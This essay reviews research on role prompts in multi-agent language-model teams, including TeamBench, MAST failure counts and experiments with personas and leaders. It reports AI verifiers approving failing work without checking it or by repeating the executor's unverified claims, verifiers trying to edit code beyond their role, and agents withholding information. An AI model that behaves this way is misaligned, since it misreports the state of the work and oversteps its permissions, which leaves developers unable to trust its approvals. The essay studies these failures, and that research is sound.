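Roles defined in prompts lack most of this structure, as Asici, Gürcan and Kardas argued in *Towards Engineering LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They rank ten ways to specify a role, from natural language up to mathematical notations that permit proofs, and observe that language-model agents use only natural language. They say that a role specified this way contains no interaction protocol and that the model treats it as a contextual cue. They propose that the harness store each role as an object with its own list of actions.

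This is a fair description of a bare title, but it is too sweeping for the systems that Asici and colleagues discuss. CAMEL writes a protocol into its prompts, and MetaGPT builds one into software. In the proposed design, the harness still inserts the role into a text template for the model, so any duty not programmed as an action is only text that the model can ignore. Asici and colleagues leave practical case studies to future work.

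Enforcing roles more strictly can hinder teamwork. In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) write a contract that states what each role has the authority to do, and check each message against it before the message enters the shared conversation. They want to prevent "role drift", such as a verifier that begins planning, and they report better task performance than with prompting and several other methods. But a reviewer that discovers the conflict between requirements 4 and 11 has to comment on the plan, and such a filter lets the warning through only if the contract's author gave reviewers the authority to make such comments.

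### Verification through access to information

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) makes the most developed case for enforced permissions. He observes that human institutions separate duties, restrict information and have people check each other, so they don't rely on everyone being trustworthy. People can break such rules, but he wants the harness to enforce them on agents.

Waites built a system for writing documents on this principle. A Composer drafts text from sources. A Corroborator sees the draft and the sources and checks every claim. A Critic sees the draft and the task description but has no function for retrieving the sources. Waites left that function out because a reader who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. A draft passes when the Corroborator finds it substantiated and the Critic gives it at least 85 points out of 100.

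In 474 projects with Claude 4.5 models, the Corroborator judged 733 documents and rejected 52% of them for containing unsupported claims. Waites reads this nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would also produce it. Without an independent check of the verdicts, the number of false acceptances is unknown. The drafts' scores rose by about 25 points on average between the first and final versions, but these scores were not an independent check either, because the Critic awarded them.

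In one project, the Composer had to summarise a literature review, but its source was a raw search transcript with only titles, authors and snippets. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. In the second, it acknowledged the mismatch and asked for clarification, and the Corroborator rejected that too. Its third draft was a plain bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. In the fourth, it refused to fabricate a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this draft scored 85.

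Waites describes the refusal as uninstructed, but the prompt shared by all his agents tells them to acknowledge uncertainty rather than fabricate, and the Composer's own prompt forbids fabrication. The system had also read theory about institutional design, although Waites mentions an earlier refusal that happened without such reading. He concedes that he cannot separate the architecture's effect from ordinary instruction-following. He ran no controlled comparison, and the system drafted the paper under his direction.

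The rejected second draft shows a weakness in the protocol. The shared prompt barred the Composer from asking the user for clarification, and the workflow called for a document at every step. The agent's admission was accepted only once it was written as a finished document.

Waites proposes comparing his system with one in which agents are only told what they may read. This comparison would separate the effect of the permission from that of the duty instruction.

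### Four versions of one reviewer

To compare the layers in the notes service example, suppose the four reviewers below all run on the same model and receive the developer's code and the planner's summary of the task. They can also open a folder containing the full specification. The developer's two tests, one for deletion and one for restoration, both pass.

| Layer | What the reviewer gets | Predicted behaviour | How it can still fail |
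|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "You are the reviewer." | It writes comments in the style of a code review. Whether it also looks for conflicts in the specification is the open question. | It approves the code because the tests pass. |
| Duty instruction | "You are Agent 3. Compare the code with every requirement, and report any requirement that cannot be met." | It opens the specification and reports the conflict if it notices it. | It checks requirements 4 and 11 separately and finds nothing wrong with either. |
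| Protocol | "You are Agent 3." The harness sends it each draft with the specification and a form to mark every requirement as met, unmet or impossible. The planner must reply before work continues. | The planner receives a verdict on every requirement. | The verdict is wrong. |
| Enforced permission | "You are Agent 3." It can read files and run tests but cannot edit. The harness releases no code without its approval. | It cannot quietly delete the restore function, and the developer cannot bypass it. | It approves without opening the specification. |

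The reviewer with only a title has to infer that it should warn the planner. The duty instruction explicitly includes this duty, and the form has a box for the warning. The permissions let the reviewer stop a bad release but don't give it a reason to do so.

### Why a bundled comparison cannot credit the title

Developers usually add several layers at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the title. Suppose an agent with no title that sees only the code warns about the conflict in 5 of 100 runs, while an agent with the reviewer title, the duty instruction and the full specification warns in 80. This comparison doesn't show how many of the 75 extra warnings came from the title. To find out, developers could test a third agent that gets everything except the title. If it warns in 78 runs, adding the title to the rest of the package produced 2 more warnings, and if it warns in 30,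 adding the title produced 50 more.

A fair test of the title therefore keeps the other three layers the same in both conditions. Four layers, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, and the title's effect may depend on which other layers are present. Whatever its title, an agent will hardly ever find the conflict if it cannot see the specification, and may report it almost every time if its instruction is very explicit. A study in either setting could find no effect even if the title mattered in other settings.

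### The case for the title alone

The best argument that a title could suffice is that the word "reviewer" may lead a model to do what reviewers do in its training data, as well as to sound like them. A person can talk like a careful reviewer without doing the job, but the gap is smaller for a language-model agent, because sending a warning, for example, consists largely of writing one. On this view, developers don't need to list a reviewer's duties, just as they don't need to list a reviewer's vocabulary.

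*Mind Your Own Role* (2026) reports that role instructions shift a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, in consistent directions. Steering the model further in these directions can reinforce the constraints in the instructions. However, role instructions usually contain more than a title, so a title alone may not have the same effect. The steering was also meant to stop agents from overstepping their roles, and it might discourage a reviewer from questioning the specification.

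A faithful imitation of reviewers would also include some false acceptances, since many human reviews consist only of "LGTM". Writing like a reviewer doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the conflict it needs to write about.

To test the argument, researchers could plant the contradiction between requirements 4 and 11 in the specification and give two agents the same model, files, tools and messages. One prompt would say "You are the reviewer" and the other "You are Agent 3", and neither would mention checking or reporting. The results would support the argument if, over many runs, the reviewer told the planner about the contradiction more often than Agent 3 did, a similar title such as "code inspector" had much the same effect, and an irrelevant one such as "translator" did not.

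The researchers would also need to run both agents on a specification without a contradiction. If the reviewer reports more conflicts there too, the title may only have made it more likely to report a conflict, whether or not one exists.

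## What changes when role descriptions are added or removed

A clean test of a role title would change only the title and count how often the agent warns its teammates about a planted contradiction. The closest published experiments vary the role text but don't count these warnings. They usually measure whether the team succeeds, how its agents talk, or how highly another model rates the result. They can still show whether role text changes an agent's behavior and which part of the text is responsible.

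### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see each other's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

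The game is hard for agents that all reason alike. Suppose the target is 137 and every agent searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25 (a sum of 250), then all guess 12 (120), and after a few more rounds they are stuck between 13 (130) and 14 (140). To reach 137, three agents have to guess 13 while seven guess 14, and they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt gives the rules, the shared goal of helping the group reach the number, and the halving strategy. The persona prompt adds an opening paragraph describing a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third keeps the persona and also tells the agent to think about what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

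Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents on each prompt and found no significant difference in success rate between prompts. But the relationship between the agents' guesses, which Riedl measured through synergy, did differ.

Synergy is information that two sources give only in combination. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is an everyday case: the position of one switch doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together do. Two thermometers in the same room give redundant information, because either one would be enough. Riedl takes the information that two agents' current guesses, X_i and X_j, carry about their next pair of guesses, T_ij, and splits it up:

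I(X_i, X_j; T_ij) = U_i + U_j + R_ij + S_ij

Here, I is the mutual information, which measures how much the current guesses reduce uncertainty about the next ones. U_i and U_j are the parts that only agent i and only agent j supply, R_ij is the redundant part, and S_ij is the synergy. To account for patterns that arise by chance, Riedl compares each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its data.

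Synergy in this sense need not be useful, because agents can overcorrect round after round in a way that can be predicted only from their combined guesses. Riedl therefore also measures how well three agents' current guesses predict the whole group's error in the next round, which ties the agents' behaviour to the shared goal.

Significant synergy appeared in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and only 18% of the groups with the added instruction, so agents produced some synergy even without a persona. But the measure tied to the goal was indistinguishable from zero with the plain prompt and with the persona alone, and clearly above zero when the instruction was added (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴).

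The persona made agents consistently different from one another, with some guessing higher than others across rounds. The instruction increased these differences and, in Riedl's interpretation, made them complementary. One agent explained that its guess of 8 would cover the lower part of the range if another agent picked 9 or 10.

The synergy result depends somewhat on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, groups given the instruction showed no synergy after one correction for time trends (p = 0.991) but did show some against a stricter baseline (p = 0.025).

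Riedl gave groups personas drawn from a pool of 20 and found that neither the particular personas nor their diversity detectably affected success. Riedl suggests that a persona serves as a marker that lets otherwise identical agents diverge. Randomness seems to have some of the same effect, since in preliminary runs the odds of success rose by about half when Riedl raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1.

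This result bears on the claim that a role title brings duties with it. If the title "reviewer" makes an agent review, it must do so through the word's meaning, and the meaning of the personas had no measurable effect in this game. But the game was a weak test of this, because expertise in quantum engineering, for example, doesn't help an agent guess a sum.

### The same prompts on other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. These are the success rates:

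| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The rise from 51% to 71% on Qwen3 is the best evidence in the study that a persona alone can help a team succeed. With 100 groups per prompt, a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap on Llama-3.1-70B easily could be.

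The added instruction did not reliably raise success. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, did worst with it. Its groups mostly swung between guessing too high and too low, even though members differed from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1 agents turned such differences into complementary guesses when prompted to, but Llama-3.1-8B agents mostly did not. Riedl attributes this to the small model's weaker ability to reason about others.

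Qwen3's agents instead got stuck in their working notes, repeatedly trying to reconcile the halving strategy with what the others might be doing. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once.

The Decoder's *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work* reported that only the third setup produced real teamwork. This is a fair summary of the coordination measure on GPT-4.1, but those groups did not solve the game significantly more often. The instruction also tells agents to complement the group, so when they do, they are following a stated duty rather than something the persona supplied. No group received the instruction without a persona, so it remains unclear whether the persona was needed. The agents could not send messages, so the game cannot test whether a persona makes an agent warn anyone.

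### Roles that agents choose for themselves

Many developers would object that a paragraph about a quantum engineer is not really a role in a team. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, by Victoria Dochkina, deals with working roles and recommends not assigning them at all. Dochkina reports more than 25,000 runs on eight models, although the paper's three series of experiments add up to 20,810.

Dochkina's main comparison is between two protocols. In the Sequential protocol, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of those before it, picks a role for itself, and then contributes or sits out. In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and assigns roles to the rest, who work at the same time. On planning tasks with several phases, teams of 16 scored higher with the Sequential protocol on all three models:

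- Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 against 0.767.
- DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 against 0.738.
- GLM-5 scored 0.800 against 0.713.

For these scores, the language model GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. A score of 0.875 therefore means 14 points out of 16, and the worst possible answer still gets 0.25. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may prefer wordy answers, that no people graded the work and that all the tasks were synthetic. Nothing in the experiment would show whether a plan that reads well, such as one for moving a company to a new security system, would fail in practice.

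The comparison doesn't isolate roles either. Sequential agents choose their own roles, but they also see their predecessors' finished work, which the Coordinator's team does not. A pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents helps separate the two effects because it included a protocol called Shared, in which agents choose their own roles but all work at once, knowing only which roles everyone took in earlier tasks. Shared scored 0.503, Coordinator 0.640 and Sequential 0.724. If choosing roles were what helped, Shared should have beaten Coordinator. Seeing finished work explains the pattern better, and Dochkina also credits it for Sequential's success.

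The closest thing to a test of roles alone compared teams of eight with fixed roles to teams of eight with free choice of roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. On the judge's 16-point scale, free choice raised Claude's score by about a third of a point and lowered GLM-5's by nearly a whole point. Dochkina concludes that strong models benefit from autonomy while weaker ones need structure, but gives no significance test for either difference. The conclusion could be right, but two small differences in opposite directions are weak evidence for calling assigned roles an "anti-pattern".

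Dochkina also reports that Claude agents sat out in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 agents in 0.8%. Sitting out when one has nothing to add is considerate in a human team, but these agents did not come up with it unprompted, because the protocol offers every agent that choice.

### Appointing a leader

The most favourable evidence for role text is older. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave teams of agents chores in a simulated home. To prepare afternoon tea, for example, they had to find food and drink in various rooms and cupboards and carry it to a table. Without a leader, the agents often repeated each other's messages, issued conflicting orders and interrupted one another.

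Guo and colleagues then added one sentence to every agent's prompt, "Agent 1 is the leader to coordinate the task." They left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including advice to avoid repetition and to send nothing when there was nothing new. The experiment is therefore unusually close to a test of a title alone, although "to coordinate the task" also briefly assigns a duty.

Teams of three GPT-4 agents used 18% fewer tokens per step when they had a leader, 54.73 instead of 67.03. They also finished in slightly fewer steps, 54.70 instead of 57.75, though that difference could be chance. Multiplying tokens per step by the number of steps gives roughly 3,000 tokens per task with a leader and 3,900 without one. This fits the idea that a leader cuts redundant talk, but Guo and colleagues counted tokens, not redundant messages.

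GPT-3.5-turbo teams did not show the same saving. With a leader, they used more tokens per step (59.87 instead of 53.73) but finished about 10% sooner, so their total token use hardly changed. Guo and colleagues call the gain in speed statistically significant, but this is true only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1. When they combined one GPT-4 agent with two Llama2-70B agents, appointing the GPT-4 agent as leader made the team slower and led it to communicate more.

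The leader sentence also seems to have changed the kinds of messages each agent sent. In mixed teams of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo agents without a leader, about half of all messages were attempts to direct another agent, and fewer than 10% were requests for guidance. In teams with a leader, more than 60% of the leader's messages gave directions. The other agents gave fewer orders than agents in leaderless teams, and shared and requested more information. GPT-4 classified the messages, and its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on a sample of only 20 messages.

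Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a title brings unstated duties. The followers reported more, even though the added sentence didn't tell them to report what they found. A title given to one agent may therefore change how its teammates behave, which a test of only the titled agent would miss. The effect was modest, and it was found in early models, in an environment where reporting the location of a pudding was the obvious thing to do.

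Guo and colleagues also added a sentence telling agents that they could correct the leader if its instructions were wrong. GPT-4 teams then finished in 50.70 steps on average and GPT-3.5-turbo teams in 94.20, compared with 54.70 and 92.90 with a leader but without the added sentence. Neither change was statistically significant, and both teams talked more. The researchers evidently did not expect agents to correct a leader without permission, or at least thought the permission worth stating.

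*Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026) finds a similar influence on how agents talk when they argue over subjects such as land use. Agents rebutted each other much more often and held more consistent positions when the prompt described their persona and task. The persona and task were added as one block, so either could be responsible. In the notes service, rebuttal would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a developer agent that consistently defends its design might be slower to admit that requirements 4 and 11 cannot both hold.

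### Rotating role prompts

Role text is often one part of a larger system, and removing the other parts shows how much it does alone. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Its four roles all run on the same model. A Generator proposes formulas, an Analyst looks for missing terms, a Simplifier shortens formulas, and a Reviewer checks that they are valid and numerically stable. Software decides which role acts next and which past results that role sees. For example, after a run of invalid formulas, the Reviewer receives a record of the failures.

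Zhao and colleagues tested a version that kept the four role prompts but rotated them in a fixed order. On 45 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, this version solved 11 on the validation data, while the full system solved 14. On harder data, outside the range used for the search, it solved 11 and the full system solved 16. When they restored the coordination but still withheld the selected records, the system again solved 11 on the harder data. They write that most of the specialisation comes from the evidence each role sees, not from its short instructions.

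A difference of three to five tasks is small, and the experiment tested only one model on one kind of problem, so the evidence is limited. It supports the claim that role prompts alone perform worse than the full system. It doesn't show whether they are better than no roles at all, because every version had role prompts. A version with the same coordination but four agents without titles would have tested that.

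### Does calling a model an expert make it more accurate?

Developers who write "You are an expert security engineer" usually hope to improve the content of the answers as well as their tone. The evidence from single models is mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested models on 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions: no role, a general domain expert, and two methods of picking a suitable expert from 38 roles. Roles helped most with requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, where it is useful to structure an answer and explain the risks. Models did better without a role on conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology, where a short, plain explanation was more useful. The study concludes that personas mainly change the character of an answer and do not broadly improve capability.

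*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) is more favourable to role prompts. It tested prompts that assign a role and then ask the model to reason step by step. They worked best when they contained the word "expert", and removing or replacing that word usually lowered performance. Replacing it with "amateur" lowered performance the most on every model. In several cases, a role alone also outperformed both a plain prompt and a request for step-by-step reasoning without a role.

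So a single word can affect the quality of an answer. One possible explanation is that amateurs' answers in the training data contain more mistakes, and the model treats "amateur" as a hint to write that kind of answer. This would also support the case for titles, because it means the word affects the substance of the answer as well as its vocabulary. But the models in these experiments were answering questions they had been given, and nobody asks the developer of the notes service whether requirements 4 and 11 are compatible. A title would have to make the developer raise the issue without being asked, and higher accuracy on trivia is weak evidence that it will.

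In teams that debate a question before answering, the value of role text seems to depend on the subject. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) used an automatic procedure to rewrite the role prompts that performed worst. This helped more on medical exam questions than on difficult science questions, where improving the prompt that merges the agents' answers was more useful. But rewriting a role prompt can add many kinds of instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to the role title itself.

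### How agents fail in assigned roles

Records of failed runs show how teams with assigned roles go wrong. The standard way to classify these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, and a language model assigns each failure to one or more of 14 types. The frameworks include ChatDev and CrewAI, which both centre on job titles.

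One of the 14 failure types is "disobey role specification", which *LumiMAS* (2025) explains as deviating from assigned responsibilities or confusing one role with another. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks down failures by type in what it describes as runs of its own agents. The percentages for its three broad categories add up to 100%, so its figures are shares of all failures, not the chance that a run fails in a given way.

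| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

The two kinds of verification failure together account for 17.3% of failures, more than eleven times the share of role breaches. Agents failed to ask for clarification between four and five times as often as they breached their roles. In these runs, agents rarely left their roles and far more often performed them badly.

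In the notes service, a reviewer would breach its role if it started rewriting the restore function, while approving the code without reading requirement 11 would probably count as incomplete verification. A firmer reminder to act as the reviewer might prevent the rewriting, but it is less likely to prevent the careless approval, because that agent already appears to be acting as a reviewer.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. An agent that approves work without checking it has arguably deviated from its responsibilities too, so the labels for verification failures and role breaches overlap. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models, given the same outputs and the same definitions, disagreed about what had caused a failure. *Maat* (2026) leaves out frequencies for individual types because the percentages in the latest revision of MAST differ from those in earlier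 drafts. The gap between verification failures and role breaches is probably too wide for these problems to erase, but they may change the order of the rarest types.

The figure for withholding information, 0.8%, may be low partly because agents in many systems all see the same information and so have nothing to withhold. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST labels to conversations among small Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, on benchmarks that include tasks where agents hold private facts. A judge model labelled 18.5% of those conversations as containing withholding. This is a share of conversations, whereas the 0.8% is a share of failures, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that withholding is more common when agents have something to withhold. Training the models to collaborate left the rate practically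 unchanged at 18.7%, while coordination failures as a whole fell from 67.8% to 62.0%.

MAST also combines failures that call for different remedies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) separates "no re-check" from "detection without consequence", which it maps to incomplete and incorrect verification respectively. Judging by the names, a reviewer that never compares the code with the specification is an example of the first, and one that records that requirements 4 and 11 conflict but still approves the code is an example of the second. A role title might conceivably help with either, but an agent that has already found the conflict mainly needs a reason to report it.

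Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better base models will not be enough and that a team's organisation also matters. The failure counts fit this view but cannot prove it, because they do not cover comparable teams without roles. Role breaches may be rare because agents follow their titles, or because the harness gives them few chances to do anything else.

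### What role text has been shown to change

The strongest evidence is that role text changes how agents express themselves and how they differ from one another. Personas made GPT-4.1 agents behave in distinct and stable ways, and a single sentence about a leader changed who gave orders and who reported. Role text also sometimes improves results, as the persona did for Qwen3 in the guessing game, but the gains vary too much between models and tasks for developers to rely on them.

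None of these experiments shows that a role title makes an agent check a teammate's work, keep a promise or announce that a goal is impossible. Most could not have shown this, because they scored only the team's result. Where agents did coordinate better, the prompt had usually told them to, or the protocol had let them see each other's finished work. The main exception is the experiment in which followers reported more to their leader. That experiment would be worth repeating on current models, with followers given a fact to report that the leader does not want to hear.

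## Whether an agent called a verifier verifies

Role prompts should be most likely to produce teamwork in verifiers, because the title "verifier" names the agent's main duty, which is to monitor a teammate's work. Yet in the failure counts from teams with assigned roles, bad or missing verification was far more common than agents leaving their roles. A language model labeled each failure in those counts. A better test compares a verifier's verdict on a piece of work with the result of an ordinary program that tests the same work.

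*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is such a test. It has 851 task templates in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have to cooperate, mostly on software and data problems. The researchers adapted 650 of the templates from bug reports in open-source projects. In another 161, the full specification contains critical constraints that appear nowhere else, so an agent that never sees the specification cannot work them out from the code.

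### Three roles and a separate grader

Each role runs in its own container, a closed-off environment that holds only the files and tools for that role. All three agents can send messages, but otherwise their permissions differ:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Reads | No access | Reads |
| Short brief | Reads | Reads | No access |
| Code | No access | Reads and edits | Reads |
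| Commands and tests | Cannot run | Runs | Cannot run |
| Executor's logs | No access | Writes | Reads |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Writes |

In TeamBench, no single agent can read the specification, edit the code and certify the result. If the notes service were a TeamBench task, the planner and the verifier would receive requirements 4 and 11. The executor might receive only a statement that the service stores customers' notes, unless the planner passed on more.

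The verifier's short prompt tells the agent to "check every requirement" and to record a pass only when all are satisfied. Otherwise, the agent should record a failure and send feedback to the executor. The verifier has a title, a duty instruction, a protocol and enforced permissions. Kim and colleagues' results can show whether this whole package is enough to make an agent verify, but not what the title adds, because they never ran the same agent under a neutral name.

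A script grades the finished work without any language model. It runs checks, typically about ten in the tasks written for the benchmark. The partial score is the share of checks the work satisfies, and a full pass requires all of them.

To find out what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran the tasks under five conditions:

- **Solo:** One agent reads the full specification, edits the code and certifies the result.
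- **Restricted:** One agent has the executor's tools and only the brief.
- **Full Team:** The planner, the executor and the verifier work together.
- **Team, No Plan:** The executor works from the brief, and the verifier checks the result against the specification.
- **Team, No Evaluate:** The planner instructs the executor, and nobody certifies the result.

Keeping the specification from the agent that writes the code should lower its score. The Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) measures how much of that loss the team makes up by passing information along:

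TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) / max(0.05, S_solo − S_restricted)

S is the score under each condition. The 0.05 keeps the index from becoming very large on tasks where the specification hardly matters, and the summaries exclude those tasks.

In one task, a project that combines three programming languages fails to build because the languages require different file layouts. Only the specification gives the correct layout. The restricted agent picked a wrong one and scored 0.10. The solo agent had the specification but spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build, and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00, so its index is (1.00 − 0.10) / (0.45 − 0.10), or about 2.57. (Kim and colleagues print 2.00 for this task, which does not follow from their formula.) An index of 1 would mean that the team had fully made up for the missing specification, and this team did much better. The verifier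 helped by rejecting two attempts that broke the build.

Information often got lost between planner and executor. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's side of the exchange contained on average 79% of the specification's critical terms, but only 24% appeared in the commands the executor ran and their output. The 24% figure is a lower bound, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. Still, an executor that misses a requirement cannot notice the omission by itself, and the verifier is the last agent that could catch it.

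### Prompted and enforced roles

Most frameworks assign roles only in prompts. To see what enforcing roles changes, Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs on 25 tasks with models from three companies, of which 400 valid runs remained after exclusions. In the prompt-only condition, the agents shared tools and a message history and differed only in their instructions. In the enforced condition, each agent had its own container and message history. In a third condition, the agents had separate tools but shared a message history.

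Teams passed 42.7% of tasks with prompted roles and 40.5% with enforced roles, a difference well within chance. The third condition had a pass rate of 48.0%, but 48 of its 150 runs were missing, largely because of a usage quota on one model. Counting the missing runs as failures lowers the rate to 32.7%, so Kim and colleagues treat that condition as inconclusive.

The agents' behavior looked quite different. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompted roles and 72 times with enforced ones. Several details cast doubt on whether enforcement made them keep to their role.

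The enforced verifiers had no permission to edit anything, but they tried to 72 times. The restriction blocked the edits without removing the tendency to attempt them. Heng (2026) saw something similar in *Global Coherence*, where agents kept asking for more commands when a harness capped the number their team could run.

The counting method may also exaggerate the drop. Kim and colleagues explain in an appendix that they counted individual turns, not runs, which is why the excluded runs do not alter the ratio. But a verifier whose first edit succeeds can make ten more, while one that gets an error message may give up, so a few long rewriting sessions could account for much of the difference.

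Enforcement also removed the shared history. In the prompt-only condition, the verifier's input contained the executor's work, including its edits, and a language model may simply continue that pattern. The condition with separate tools and a shared history could have shown whether the history mattered, but it lost a third of its runs.

Overall, role breaches were about as common with enforcement (6.2% of turns) as with prompts (6.4%), because executors did more of their own planning (416 events, up from 261). The extra planning may have been sensible, since executors had only a brief to work from.

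Enforcement thus seems mainly to have removed the verifier's opportunity to rewrite the code. That may be enough for a developer who wants an independent check. Repairing a failing teammate's code can count as backup behaviour, but a verifier that rewrites the code and then approves it has approved its own work. A team's pass rate doesn't show whether anyone other than the code's author looked at the result.

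### How often verifiers approved failing work

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues measured the verdicts using all 27 ways of assigning three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, to the three roles. They ran each combination three times on each of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with both a verdict and a grade.

The grader failed 778 of those 1,083 submissions. The verifiers approved 384 of these 778 (49.4%), which were false acceptances. They rejected only 20 of the 305 submissions that passed.

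| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |

A developer who uses such a team sees the verdict but not the grade, and so needs to know how far to trust an approval. Of the verifiers' 669 approvals, only 285 (43%) went to work that passed. Since 28% of all submissions passed, an approval was some evidence of quality, but it was wrong more often than right. Rejections were much more reliable, with 394 of 414 (95%) correct. Gemini-3 Flash's approvals were almost no evidence of quality, because it approved 81% of the passing work and 77% of the failing work.

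The results depend on how the 942 runs without a usable verdict are counted. Some ended in harness errors or timeouts, and in others the verifier never finished its turn. If each counts as a rejection of failing work, the false acceptance rate falls to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). This figure applies to a team whose harness releases nothing without an approval, though a crash that blocks a release is hardly verification. If each instead counts as a mistake by the verifier, verifiers failed in 66.5% of all runs, but that is too harsh because the harness caused some of the missing verdicts.

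The gaps also make it hard to compare the models. Each served as verifier in 675 runs, but GPT-5.4 Mini left a usable verdict in 82% of them and Gemini-3 Flash in 29%, so they judged different sets of submissions. All three models are small and inexpensive. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model on the benchmark's leaderboard, was not in the rotation and might have verified more carefully.

Some of the false acceptances may result from overly strict grading. A grading script can require a detail that a reasonable reader of the specification would not, and a submission that fails one check in ten counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 leaderboard tasks and kept 57. Their criteria included evidence that some solution passes the grader. On those tasks the false acceptance rate was 38.7%. The audit did not include an expert review of each task, so the true rate could be lower, but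 it would have to be much lower for these approvals to be reliable.

### What the verifiers did instead of checking

Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 false acceptances and found three recurring patterns. Some verifiers, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without checking it against the requirements. In the rest, the verifier started changing the code instead of judging it.

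In the notes service, the executor tests deletion and restoration separately, and both tests pass. A verifier that repeats the executor's claim would therefore miss the conflict between requirements 4 and 11.

The verifier gave these approvals even though its prompt ordered it to check every requirement and it had permission to read the specification. The failure therefore can't be explained by a role title that leaves its duties unstated. Kim and colleagues suggest that the harness could demand evidence along with the verdict. If the verifier had to fill in a form citing the line of code that satisfies each requirement, unsupported approvals would at least be easier to spot, though a model could also fill in the form carelessly.

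### People in the same roles

A human verifier might not have caught these errors. Kim and colleagues had 18 people complete 40 sessions under the same division of access. One person did the whole task in 12 sessions, a human verifier worked with an AI planner and an AI executor in 17, and people filled all three roles in the other 11.

The people who worked with agents approved the work in 16 of 17 cases, but the grader passed four. Their sessions took a median of 3 minutes and two recorded actions. The all-human teams took 26 minutes and 39 actions, and spent much of their effort finding out what their teammates knew. Their verifiers approved all 11 submissions, and the grader passed none of them.

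The number of full passes in that last result is a lower bound, because a full pass depended on a software test that the researchers could not fully reproduce when they regraded the human work. The median submission from the all-human teams still satisfied 83% of the checks. But the verifiers had declared the work complete, and nothing suggests that it was.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed the members of the all-human teams about what had gone wrong. Of the 32 responses, 17 named time pressure, 14 named information missing across roles, and only 4 named missed verification. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the high false acceptance rate among agents. But people who wrongly believe that their work passed have no reason to report a missed error, so the survey is weak evidence of how well they verified. The participants considered the verifier role worthwhile and rated it 3.75 out of 5,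 about the same as the executor's efficiency (3.72) and early planning (3.69).

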